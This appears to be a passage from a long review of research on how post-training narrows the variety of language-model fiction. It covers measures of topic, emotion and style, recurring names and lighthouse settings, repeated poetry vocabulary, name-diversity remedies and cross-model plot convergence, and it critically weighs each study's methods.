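To measure shifts in topic, Li and colleagues used software to turn each sentence into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. The distance between the lists for two consecutive sentences is the size of the jump between them. A story that stays in a kitchen for five sentences and then skips to a funeral has four small jumps and a large one. Li and colleagues divided the standard deviation of a story's jumps by their average. The result is zero if every jump is the same size and rises as a story mixes small jumps with large ones.

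A classifier gave each sentence one of 28 emotion labels. Anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust counted as conflict, while confusion, curiosity, realisation and surprise formed another group. Many sentences were neutral. The classifier put only about two thirds of its test sentences in the right group. Li and colleagues estimate that this error rate would make a true gap of 20 percentage points between people and the model look like a gap of 10, so the errors probably hide differences more than they create them.

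To measure style, a different network turned each sentence into numbers meant to reflect how it is written, regardless of its subject. Averaging these numbers over a continuation gives its position, and the variance of the positions shows how much the style changes from story to story. A value of 1 means the continuations vary as much as the human endings do.

These are the results for The New Yorker:

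| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Conflict sentences | 20% | 47% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Style variance between stories | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The finished model's average jump between topics is slightly larger than people's, but its jumps are more alike in size. In one pair of endings, both about snorkelling, the human narrator floats and wishes the moment would last forever. Then a bell clangs on the boat, lunch is ready and the trip is over. In the model's ending, a shadow slides across the sand, and the story stays with the narrator's fear until the shadow dissolves. In another pair, the human writer skips straight from a night at the pub to "Election day is finally here",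 while in the model's version the friends go on planning their street party. Li and colleagues describe this as the difference between splicing and bridging. They chose the examples to illustrate the numbers, so the pairs don't show how common the pattern is.

A lower score could also mean only that the model writes a different mix of sentences. To check this, Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each continuation 200 times and measured it again. The human endings were more uneven in their real order than when shuffled by 0.023, compared with 0.005 for the finished model. Most of the gap between people and the model therefore comes from how they order their sentences.

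"Flat" is also too general a word for the emotional change. The finished model's endings contain slightly more sadness and fear than the magazine's, but they lack anger and puzzlement, which plots tend to depend on.

### Three kinds of fiction, one kind of ending

The human stories differ more by source than the finished model's endings to the same stories. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together account for 41% of sentences in the New Yorker endings, about 26% in Tell Me A Story and 23% on StoryStar. In the finished model's endings, the figures are 21%, 20% and 17%. Differences in style between sources almost disappear in the model's versions. On a scale where 0 means that two collections are indistinguishable in style, the widest gap between sources is 0.61 for the human stories and 0.01 for the model's versions.

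This happened even though the model had been instructed to keep the voice of the opening it was given. A longer opening made almost no difference. The finished model's style was 0.52 from the magazine's on this scale after 40% of a New Yorker story and 0.51 after 90%. Ghods and colleagues had found in their class project that a little context eliminated the sameness. Here several pages of context didn't restore the style, though the two projects measured different things.

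With training, the endings converge on a style close to amateur fiction. The model's style moved away from The New Yorker and towards Tell Me A Story, with the distance to the latter falling from 0.09 for the base model to 0.02 for the finished one. It was already near StoryStar and moved slightly nearer. "Average prose" here means roughly the style of a competent workshop writer, which the finished model produces whatever text it is given.

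Some of the distance from The New Yorker may be due to the age of the stories, because the magazine's go back to 1945 and StoryStar's come from a modern website. A model that continued a 1950s story in excellent present-day English would lose points here, although it would also have ignored the voice it was supposed to continue.

### The base model was odd too

The base model already writes differently from humans, so the later stages of training don't start from a human style. Its New Yorker endings have more than twice the human share of conflict, and their style varies six times as much from story to story as that of the human endings. In one example from Tell Me A Story, a painter wakes after a painted room has seemed to spill into ordinary life. The human writer has him smell bacon frying. The base model writes, "Something was terribly wrong. Paul. The painting." The finished model has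 him sit up with creaking joints, "strangely refreshed".

The figure of six is misleading, though, because the base model's New Yorker endings averaged only 12 sentences, against 56 for the human ones, and averages over fewer sentences vary more. When Li and colleagues compared all the endings on an eight-sentence basis, the base model's variance fell to 2.5 times the human level. The excess appeared only for The New Yorker. For the other two sources, the base model's style varied about as much as people's or somewhat less, and its share of conflict sentences was almost the same as theirs. Its surplus of surprise and curiosity appeared for all three sources.

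Li and colleagues suggest that the web contains too much emotionally heated writing, which may explain the surprise and curiosity but not why the conflict appeared only after New Yorker openings. They also tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. All three overdid the emotion in their New Yorker endings, but those endings varied in style less than half as much as the human ones. So base models don't generally have a wide range of styles.

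The comparison between the base model and SFT has a bigger problem, because two things change at once. The SFT model has new weights, and it also receives an instruction. Li and colleagues therefore ran the base model again with the instruction added as plain text. They recalculated everything on matched stories, so the numbers differ somewhat from those above:

| New Yorker | Human | Base, opening only | Base with instruction | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
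|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Conflict, surprise or curiosity | 41% | 79% | 69% | 37% | 22% | 21% |
| Style variance between stories | 1.00 | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The instruction alone, without any training, reduced the style variance from 3.02 to 0.70. That is over 90% of the fall that would otherwise be attributed to SFT. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their style result for this step combines the effects of the instruction and SFT. The instruction had the opposite effect on topic jumps, bringing the base model almost exactly to the human level, so the later decline in topic jumps comes from training.

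### Which stage is responsible

With the instruction held roughly constant, which stage changes the fiction most depends on the measure. SFT accounts for about two thirds of the decline in unevenness and DPO for the rest. SFT also removes more of the emotion than DPO does, but it leaves the model close to the human level, and DPO then takes it far below. The two stages reduce the variance of style equally. RLVR changes very little and sometimes slightly reverses the trend.

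Li and colleagues also measured how much the five continuations of a single opening differed from one another in style, which is the closest of their comparisons to what people notice when they ask a chatbot for the same thing twice. With the base model's variance set to 1, the variance was 0.83 after SFT, 0.37 after DPO and 0.43 after RLVR, so most of the drop came at the DPO stage. The drop from SFT to DPO is also more reliable than the comparisons with the base model, because the SFT and DPO models received the same instruction and wrote endings of similar length.

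Only Olmo has been measured stage by stage. For the other three families, Li and colleagues could compare only the base model with the finished assistant. In every family and for every source, the assistant moved more evenly between topics and used fewer sentences of conflict, surprise or curiosity than the base model. Both changes therefore look general. The results for style were less consistent, and Llama's assistant varied its style more than its base model did on all three sources, so the shift to a single style may depend on how the model is trained.

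A different measure gives a similar result for an older Olmo. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) fed a base model ten answers to the same prompt, one after another, and measured how unpredictable the last one was given the earlier ones. If it is easy to predict, the answers are alike. They multiplied this unpredictability by a measure of how plausible the answers were, so that gibberish wouldn't count as variety. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, the score fell at SFT, then again at DPO and RLVR. This is only indirect evidence about stories, because the prompts were mostly general requests and the answers stopped at 100 tokens.

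Karouzos and colleagues found that among the smaller Olmo 3 models, one line lost most of its variety at SFT, and the other also lost a good deal at DPO. They argue that DPO has little effect on a model that is already narrow, because the preferred and rejected answers both resemble what it would have written anyway. If so, how much variety a stage removes depends on how much the earlier stages left, which may explain why different stages get blamed for the loss.

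SFT can even restore variety. The Instruct model's fine-tuning started from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model. That Think model had learned from the answers of just two other models. Fine-tuning on a broader set of answers then recovered about 40% of the lost variety on a typical task. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who care about variety to collect example answers from many models with different training.

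Those example answers make it harder to blame SFT instead of human taste. Karouzos and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources for the Instruct model, and OpenAI had already tuned its assistants on people's preferences. Olmo may pick up those preferences by imitating their answers, even though nobody compares two answers at this stage. Janus was wrong about the method used to train text-davinci-002, but that model also learned from human preferences, by imitating answers that people had rated highly.

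The checkpoints can therefore show when Olmo's fiction lost its variety, but they can't show whose taste it came to reflect. Li and colleagues list several possible causes, including raters who reward conventional writing (discussed in a later section) and example answers written mainly to complete tasks. To separate these causes, they would have had to retrain the model with one part of its training changed at a time, which they didn't do.

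### Flattening or editing?

Li and colleagues reject, for two reasons, the idea that training simply edits the base model's wild drafts into publishable prose. This would be a kinder reading of the numbers, since an editor also cuts melodrama, smooths erratic transitions and keeps the style under control.

They argue that the finished model overshoots, ending up further from human levels of emotion than the base model was, but their figures don't really support this. The finished model is 12 percentage points below the human share of conflict, while the base model was 27 points above it. The finished model is also closer on surprise and curiosity. It is further away only on neutral sentences, by about one point.

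The argument works better if it starts from the SFT model, which is closer to the human endings than any other checkpoint on all three emotional measures. If training was editing the base model's drafts, the editing should have stopped at SFT. DPO then cut surprise and curiosity from 26% of sentences to 14%, compared with 21% in the human endings.

The other reason is that training moves the model's style away from that of The New Yorker, which has professional editors. Even allowing for differences in period, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model is learning to edit well. The stories those editors published also differ from one another in style about twice as much as the finished model's endings do.

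These measurements don't show that readers would find the endings flat. Li and colleagues didn't ask anyone to read them and make no claim about quality. An even rhythm might bore some readers but help others follow the plot. Karouzos and colleagues report the only judgment of quality for this family of models, and it came from a language model, which overwhelmingly preferred the tuned stories. Software also supplied the measures of topic and style, and Li and colleagues warn that it was trained mostly on web prose and may exaggerate how unusual literary writing is. They repeated the style test with simple counts, such as how often commas and dialogue appear. By these counts, the finished model's endings varied about 73% as much as the human ones, which is still a reduction, but a smaller one than the software measured.

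### When tuned models score as more novel

Two studies from 2025 find that post-training makes creative output more novel or more diverse. This seems to contradict the findings above, but most of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "novel" and "diverse".

In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a novelty score to reward text that is both new and good. They searched an early Olmo model's training data for every run of four, five or six words in the model's output, and calculated the share that never occurred there. GPT-4o rated the quality of each output. The novelty score is the harmonic mean of that share and the quality rating, which is high only when both are high.

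The tuned model beat its base version on short children's stories, single lines of poetry and practical puzzles about using objects. In the poetry, the share of five-word sequences that were new rose from 41% to 71%, and quality rose from 0.39 to 0.62 on a 0-to-1 scale. In the stories, the share of new sequences rose only from 37% to 42%.

This is good evidence that tuning doesn't simply make a model recite its training data. But Padmakumar and colleagues took only one output for each prompt and compared it with the training data, not with the model's other outputs. A model could write a hundred stories with the same plot and still score well if the wording of each was new. They also tested only one pair of base and tuned models. They mention earlier work in which a similar score fell after RLHF, and suggest the results may differ because the earlier researchers searched the internet at large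 instead of the model's own training data.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, did compare outputs with one another. They gave 100 story prompts to several versions of Llama, took 32 stories for each prompt and had GPT-4.1-mini judge both the quality of the stories and how much pairs of them overlapped in ideas and themes. Their score for a pair is

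quality of one story × quality of the other × (1 − similarity)

Suppose two base-model stories each have a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2. Together they score 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.07. Two tuned stories with a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.7 score 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.19. The tuned pair scores more than twice as high, although its stories are far more alike.

Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models wrote much less diverse stories than SFT models, but scored higher on diversity when the results were weighted by quality. The preference-tuned models also used a greater variety of four-word phrases. Karouzos and colleagues saw the same split in the Think model's stories, which became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. Counting phrases and comparing plots can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same stories.

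The weighting by quality is reasonable for someone who wants twenty usable story ideas, but it is a poor guide to whether a model's stories resemble one another, since a model can raise its score by writing better versions of the same story. Shypula and colleagues separated the two effects for computer programs, where software can check whether an answer runs. Preference tuning produced more programs that ran, and more distinct ones overall. Among the programs that ran, however, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more often than the SFT models did. If the same is true of stories, tuning might give an editor more good drafts to choose from, even though those drafts would be more alike.

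## The lighthouse keeper called Elias: where recurring story elements come from

Averages over thousands of endings can show that a model's fiction has narrowed, but a repeated detail is easier to trace because researchers can search the training data for it. The best-known example is a lighthouse keeper called Elias. In 2026, the software engineer Daniel May noticed that several chatbots often began their stories with lighthouses, clockmakers or explorers, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*. Hardly anyone had searched Google for "Elias Thorne" before late 2025. The character has since spread to self-published books, YouTube and fake news sites.

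### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, measured the repetition of story elements and then looked for its source. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Think version of Olmo 3. They gave each model five bare requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", a thousand times each, which produced 20,000 stories for $180. They chose small models to save money, but report that larger models from the same families write similar stories.

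Another language model then picked out the characters' names, jobs and settings. Hamilton and Mimno kept the words that at least half of the models had used, then used a statistical test to separate the most widespread from the rest. This left eleven core words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and the jobs keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of them appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" is in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories have the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". In a typical story by Gemini, Elias has spent forty years in a lighthouse that signals to the stars, and every night he climbs 212 steps to tend a captured nebula.

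Hamilton and Mimno describe the models as differing little, but although all four write about lighthouses, Gemini, GPT and Olmo each have a different characteristic name. Gemini used "Elias" about 10,750 times per million words, GPT and Olmo about 900 times, and Claude 9 times. "Mara" comes almost entirely from GPT, and "Elara" mostly from Olmo.

### Searching novels, the web and the training data

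The name Elias is rare in human fiction, so models probably don't use it just because people do. Hamilton and Mimno counted the core words in 2,700 English-language novels published between 2007 and 2021 and found "Elias" 2.7 times per million words. Of 272,600 stories by amateur writers on a Reddit forum for writing prompts, only 50 contain an Elias and 235 a lighthouse.

Hamilton and Mimno next checked the web text used in pretraining. Outsiders can search the training data of only one of the four models, Olmo, so they trained a classifier to find the fiction in Olmo's web text. The classifier missed very little fiction, but about a quarter of the passages it accepted in testing were not fiction. The core words were still rare in the passages it selected. Finally, they ran the same classifier over Olmo's post-training data and found 78,958 stories.

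These are the rates per million words for the names and the two commonest core words:

| | Novels | Web fiction | Olmo's post-training fiction | Olmo's output | Output of all four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 | 1,221 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 | 1,495 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 | 3,005 |

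Hamilton and Mimno emphasise the jump from 52.7 to 2,428 for "Elias", but most of those Eliases come from Gemini, whose training data nobody outside Google can search. Comparing Olmo's output with Olmo's own data is fairer. "Elias" is about 17 times as common in Olmo's output as in the fiction in its post-training data, "Elara" about 60 times and "lighthouse" nearly 200 times.

The table also suggests that the names and the lighthouse have different origins. "Elara" is very rare in novels and on the web, so Olmo very probably picked it up in post-training. The most likely source is other models, since two of them, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the example answers for the Think version, as Karouzos and colleagues note. The lighthouse is only about twice as common in the post-training fiction as in novels, and "keeper" is rarer there than in web fiction, so Olmo's lighthouse keepers can't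 be explained by an abundance of lighthouse stories in its training data.

### Does the trail lead to preference data?

Only about 3,000 of the post-training stories, or 3.8%, contain a core word. Their share rises from stage to stage:

| Training data | Stories | Share with a core word |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Hamilton and Mimno infer that a small set of examples can influence a model disproportionately when a powerful alignment method is applied to it. They point to preference data that all current models were probably trained on. The idea is plausible, because preference tuning doesn't have to preserve the proportions in its data. If a judge slightly favours gentle stories about solitary craftsmen, training can turn a pattern found in 8% of the examples into the usual answer.

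But the rising percentages are weaker evidence than they look. About 70% of the stories with a core word are in the SFT data, because it has many more stories. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the preferred answer in each DPO pair. If Elias was just as common in the rejected answers, DPO would not have trained the model to favour him. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, so it does not imitate the stories in the dataset.

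The 3.8% is also not enough to judge how much training amplified the pattern. Most of the post-training stories come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and its derivatives. Hamilton and Mimno sorted the stories by topic and found a lot of fan fiction about Japanese series, video games and American cartoons, which is unlikely to feature a lighthouse keeper. We would need to know how often lighthouses appear in answers to open requests like "Write a story", and the study doesn't give that figure. It could be far higher than 3.8%, in which case Olmo may have copied its examples fairly closely. The core words are unevenly spread, appearing in 2.6% of the WildChat stories but 20.4% of those from a set of exercises in following several instructions at once.

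The direct test would be to retrain Olmo without those 3,000 stories, which Hamilton and Mimno didn't do. It would take much less compute to give "Write a story" to each of Olmo's public checkpoints and see when lighthouses start to appear, but they tested only the finished model.

They offer an explanation but label it speculation. Many of the post-training stories contain adult material or other people's characters. If alignment teaches a model to avoid both, it may fall back on the safest stories left. Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* said nobody had known the reason "until now", though it kept the word "might". The conjecture could explain why a default story is never about a cartoon character, but not why it has a lighthouse, since many other settings are just as harmless.

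### Planting a metaphor

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, ran the kind of training experiment that the Elias study lacks, but with metaphors instead of stories. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y". They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each of five topics that the 30 metaphors had not covered: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For every topic except hope, one metaphor was clearly the most common. The model usually described time as a river, for example.

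Next, they added a single metaphor for each topic to the training data and repeated the process. When the new metaphor used the image that the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers. When it used the model's sixth choice, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. Absurd food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, and the model kept writing about rivers. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but can't introduce it.

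The second half of that conclusion is too strong. The model did learn the implausible metaphor for time when it was repeated five to seven times. Real training sets are full of repetition, especially when one or two models have written most of the answers. The results therefore fit both halves of the Elias puzzle. Olmo could have learned "Elara", a name almost absent from its web text, through repetition. The lighthouse could be more like the river, an image that pretraining had already made likely and that needed little further training.

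Fortier and colleagues also found that base models give less varied answers when a prompt sounds like an assistant. When asked to complete a metaphor about time, Llama's base model compared it to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same request, 87% of its answers compared time to a river. With the same opening, 85% of answers from Olmo's base model and 76% from Qwen's called time a thief.

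They take this as evidence that the sameness begins in pretraining. That may be right, but recent base models have already trained on some instructions and model-written text, so "Happy to help" may lead a base model to imitate earlier assistants, whose habits came from their own tuning. Fortier and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Qwen, which needed less prompting to converge.

The four companies' models could share these story elements even if the companies never shared a dataset. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) studied tasks that call for random answers and found that a "seed" answer in one family's base model predicted what a different family settled on after alignment. If stories work the same way, models trained on separate data could all end up writing about lighthouses because their base models already slightly favoured them. The companies could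 also have trained on one another's output, and the published evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### A million poems

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, looked for similar habits on a much larger scale. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had each of 19 models write a request for every combination, so that no single wording would steer the results. Sixteen open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then answered all the requests, producing about 1.1 million poems, or roughly 70,000 per model.

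Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and Mistral's smallest Ministral model used it in 65%. Most other recurring words and images were particular to one model family. Google's Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. One of OpenAI's open models used "quiet" in two thirds of its poems. The Ministral models began about one poem in six with "In twilight's hush", and Gemma's poems often mentioned dust motes. Eleven models wrote a total of 1,219 poems called "The Weight of Light". When asked for a haiku about incarceration, Olmo began with "Cold stone walls confine" and Llama with "Cold steel walls confine".

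To measure this concentration, Matthews and Hamilton took the most frequent 1% of each model's distinct content words and calculated how much of the poetry they accounted for, counting each word once per poem. The share was between 46% and 62% for the models, compared with about 25% for 1,442 published poems from the Poetry Foundation. For pairs of rhyming words, it was between 31% and 50% for the models and 12% for the published poems.

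The real gap is probably smaller, because most of the new words a collection gains as it grows are rare. If 1,442 poems contain 10,000 different words, the most common 1% is 100 words. If 70,000 poems contain 40,000 different words, the most common 1% is 400 words, which will cover more of the text even if the style is identical. Matthews and Hamilton warn that the human collection is far smaller and unbalanced, and that published poets are a demanding standard. Samples of 1,442 poems from each model would have been a better comparison.

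The models also used many rare words and rhymes. Counting only rhymes within two lines of each other, the least varied model rhymed nearly 3,800 different words and the most varied rhymed more than 6,900. Each model family also used words that no other family did. Some are errors, such as "unwavsystem", where Olmo seems to have produced the token for "system" instead of an apostrophe. Much of the vocabulary unique to Ministral is French. But Qwen wrote "unrelentless" in 20 poems, and one of OpenAI's models described a "dimened room", which might be a misspelling of "dimmed" or a new word.

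### Lost range and unused range

Matthews and Hamilton call the models "lazy" because they can write varied poems but usually don't. Behind the word is a useful distinction between unused and lost range. A model's range is unused if the model still has it but needs a different context to show it, so writers hoping for a new kind of machine prose can recover it with a better request. If no prompt that a person might reasonably write would bring the range back, it is lost, and only training can restore it.

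Gemma was the only model family that used the word "initially" in its poems. The other families wrote more than 900,000 poems without it, but they can still produce the word, since any of them would use it in an essay on the French Revolution.

The long tail doesn't prove quite as much as Matthews and Hamilton think. Suppose a word has a 1 in 50,000 chance of appearing in a poem. It will probably turn up somewhere among a model's 70,000 poems, but someone who asks for one poem a day would wait more than a century, on average, to see it. Sampling on that scale can show that a word is still possible, but not that a user is likely to see it. The 248 subjects are more encouraging, because if a rare word appears when the subject calls for it, anyone can get it by naming that subject. Matthews and Hamilton accordingly advise people who want variety to avoid open-ended requests.

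Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic. They switched off the reasoning in Olmo's Think models to see whether variety would return, and on almost every task it didn't. Stories were a partial exception. Their variety of meaning rose by 0.046 from about 0.20, compared with the base model's 0.54. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights and that changes made when the model is used can't repair it on their own. But they tested only one such change and kept the same prompts, so the result is little evidence about what a different prompt could do.

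*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures how many plausible continuations a model has at each point in a text, and finds that alignment greatly reduces this number. Inserting random tokens raised it again, but it soon fell as the model continued from its own words. The paper calls such insertions "a local intervention rather than a cure". This would mean that a writer who supplies an odd opening might get a few odd sentences before the model returns to its usual voice.

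### Changing the names

Character names offer a cleaner test, because software can count and replace them without changing the rest of the story. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) compared eight ways of naming characters in 44,782 stories written in English, Spanish, French and German. They tested 20 models, counting text, image and reasoning versions separately. Every main prompt gave the model five pictograms, or words for them, to include in the story in order.

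That is much more context than "Write a story", but the same names still appeared. In about 200 stories, Gemini's text version named 75 characters Elias. "Elara" was the most common name in the text versions of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, which hints at a link with Olmo, since an earlier Qwen model wrote many of the preferred answers in Olmo's training data. In French, 16.6% of the characters were called Leo, a name given to 0.7% of French babies in 2020.

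Mozo Quesada and colleagues measure repetition by the chance that two characters picked at random have the same name:

chance of a match = Σ c(c − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of characters, c is the number who share a particular name, and the sum is over all the names. If three of ten characters are called Elias and the other seven all have different names, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is (3 × 2)/(10 × 9), or 6.7%. The actual average, with no attempt to reduce repetition, was 7.3%.

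Telling the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Repetition increased in 13 of the 20 models, though the average change was small and could have been due to chance. Giving each model a list of its 20 most common names and telling it not to use them had a bigger effect, but other names became common instead. Gemma had often used "Tiber" and now used "Hemlock". Ministral had named 30 characters Elias and now named 42 Veyra. One of the Llama models, which had seldom named its characters, now named 78 of them Zorvath. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, because a balloon squeezed in one place bulges in another.

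In their own figures, banning names cut the chance of a match from 7.3% to 1.6%. More than three quarters of the repetition therefore disappeared and the rest moved to new names, although they say that a ban only displaces it. The more serious problem was that the names sounded less like real ones. The proportion found in a register of real first names fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German.

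Their own remedy, speculative naming, leaves the choice of names until after the story. The model writes the story with placeholders and then proposes five sets of names, with a probability for each set. A program keeps count of how often the model has used each name, both in its earlier stories and in the current batch. It gives each set a weight:

weight = stated probability × e^(−λ × score)

The score adds up how common the names already are, and λ controls how heavily the program penalises common ones. If λ is 10 and 18% of earlier characters were called Elara, a set containing only "Elara", with a stated probability of 0.5, gets a weight of about 0.08. A set containing only an unused name, with a stated probability of 0.2, keeps that as its weight, so the program is more likely to choose it. A stricter version takes the most probable set in which every name accounts for less than 2%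 of characters.

The strict version reduced the chance of a match to 0.4%, while the share of real names changed little, at 44% in English. Even with the penalty λ set to zero, using placeholders and asking for five sets removed 89% of the repetition. Since nobody had changed the models' weights, this is strong evidence that they could already produce a wider range of names than they had been using. But a model with no record of its earlier stories keeps returning to the same name. In one run with λ at zero, the share of Qwen's characters called Elara stayed at about a tenth throughout 209 stories.

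Some repetition still moves to new names under the strict version, though far less than under a ban. The most common English names became Elowen, at 1.9% of characters, and Kaelen, at 1.2%. The 0.4% figure also treats "Kaelen Voss" and "Kaelen Thorne" as different names. If only first names count, the chance of a match is 1.0%, barely better than the 1.1% from another method, in which a second program checked each story against a database of used names and sent it back for revision.

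The method uses about three times as many tokens as asking for a story directly, and it isn't clear that readers gain much. Three people, one of them an author of the study, compared pairs of stories without knowing how the names had been chosen. Some pairs set the strict version against an ordinary story. When the readers had a preference, they chose the strict version's names in six of eight pairs but thought the ordinary story was more creative in seven of ten. Both results could easily be due to chance.

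Changing the names also doesn't change the rest of the story. In a separate run without the pictograms, the share of near-duplicate stories rose from 38% to 71%, and telling the models to avoid clichéd names made almost no difference to how similar the stories were.

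## Ten models, the same prompts: likeness across companies and the limits of sampling settings

Much of the complaint about machine fiction is about plot, which doesn't change when a character gets a new name. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) asked their judges to ignore names, setting and style and to compare only plots and themes. They gave the same prompts to ten models from six developers. They then tried asking for a different story and turning up the randomness, two remedies that most users would think of early on.

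### Which of two stories is closer?

The prompts come from r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum where one person posts an idea and others reply with stories. Thennal and Hatzel picked 44 prompts and two human replies to each. Every reply was 200 to 300 words long and had at least 100 upvotes. The two writers posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither was likely to have read the other's story first.

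Each model then wrote two stories for every prompt. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were among the strongest models of early 2026, though their makers have since released newer ones. Gemma 3, Olmo 3.1 and Qwen3 are open models with about 30 billion parameters. The other three were checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, one each after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The study excluded the Olmo 3 base model because it failed to write coherent stories of the right length.

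Each judgement used a triplet of stories written to the same prompt, a reference and two candidates. The judge chose the candidate that was closer to the reference in themes, events and outcome. This is easier than rating how alike two stories are on a scale of one to ten.

One triplet can't show how varied a source's stories are, but thousands can. Suppose the reference and one candidate are by GPT-5.2, and the other candidate is by a person. If GPT-5.2's stories were as varied as people's and covered the same range, the GPT-5.2 candidate would win about half the time. If it nearly always wins, the two GPT stories must share something that the human story lacks. A source's self-similarity is how often its own candidate wins when the reference is also from that source and the other candidate is from elsewhere. Thennal and Hatzel treated all the human writers as one source.

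Annotators in India and Nigeria each judged the same 100 triplets and agreed on 86% of them. The comparison of all ten models was automated. GPT-5 reduced every story to its theme, events and outcome, and another model turned these summaries into lists of numbers. The candidate with the more similar numbers was chosen as the closer match. This method agreed with the human judgements 82% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other, and made 53,240 comparisons possible.

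### A story in the middle

The models' stories were much closer to one another than to people's. When a model wrote the reference story and a person wrote one of the candidates, the human story was the closer match only 9% to 17% of the time. Self-similarity was 30.8% for people and 80% to 90% for most of the larger models, although Kimi's was 73.9%.

The human figure, 30.8%, is oddly low. It would be 50% if a person's story were as close to another person's as to a model's, so a human story is usually closer to a model's story than to another human's. The annotators found the same pattern, but only 11 of their triplets allowed this comparison, and they judged the model's story closer in eight. That could easily be luck, so the finding depends on the software.

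The figure also changes with the models in the comparison:

| Competing models | How often the human candidate was closer to a human story |
|---|---|
| All ten | 30.8% |
| The four strongest | 6.8% |
| Open models of about 30 billion parameters | 21.6% |
| Small Olmo checkpoints | 50.0% |

For the three smaller groups, GPT-5 judged the stories directly, and Thennal and Hatzel kept only the judgements in which it reported full confidence. Excluding the less certain judgements probably exaggerates the figures, though the pattern was the same without the filter.

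They conclude that the strongest models converge on a "mean" narrative. Simple geometry shows why the numbers suggest this. If four human stories sit at the corners of a square with sides of 10 units, where distance stands for difference in plot, a story at the centre is 7.1 units from each corner, while the corners are at least 10 units from one another. The central story is therefore the nearest one to every human story, even though no person wrote it. In general, when stories scatter around a mean, the average squared distance between two of them is twice the average squared distance from one of them to the mean. A model that always writes near the centre will therefore seem close to everybody's story, and its own stories will be close together. The results for the small Olmo models instead fit a tight cluster off to one side, about as far from each human story as the human stories are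 from one another.

If common plots lie near the middle of the range, a model could end up there by always choosing the most common one. This seems more likely than averaging, because plots don't blend like numbers. For example, a policeman asked for directions either gives them or refuses.

Self-similarity is also hard to interpret. If all ten models wrote the same story word for word, a judge comparing two models' stories would have to guess, and every model's self-similarity would fall towards 50%. A high score therefore means that a model both repeats itself and differs from the other models. Comparing people's scores with models' scores raises a second problem, because the two human stories come from different people, while a model's two stories come from the same model. A novelist who answered the same prompt twice might repeat herself too. The comparisons between companies avoid both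 problems. When the reference story was by one model, the annotators 91% of the time judged a different model's story to be more similar to it than a person's story.

Thennal and Hatzel attribute the convergence to scale and post-training together. Comparing the strongest models with the small Olmo ones can't separate the two causes, because they differ in almost every respect. Comparing the Olmo checkpoints with each other is more informative, because they differ only in training. The SFT checkpoint repeated itself least, at 66.7%, while the DPO and reinforcement-learning checkpoints each produced similar outputs across runs and also resembled each other. This agrees with the New Yorker experiment, in which most of the variety between continuations of one opening disappeared at DPO.

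### Other ways of measuring likeness

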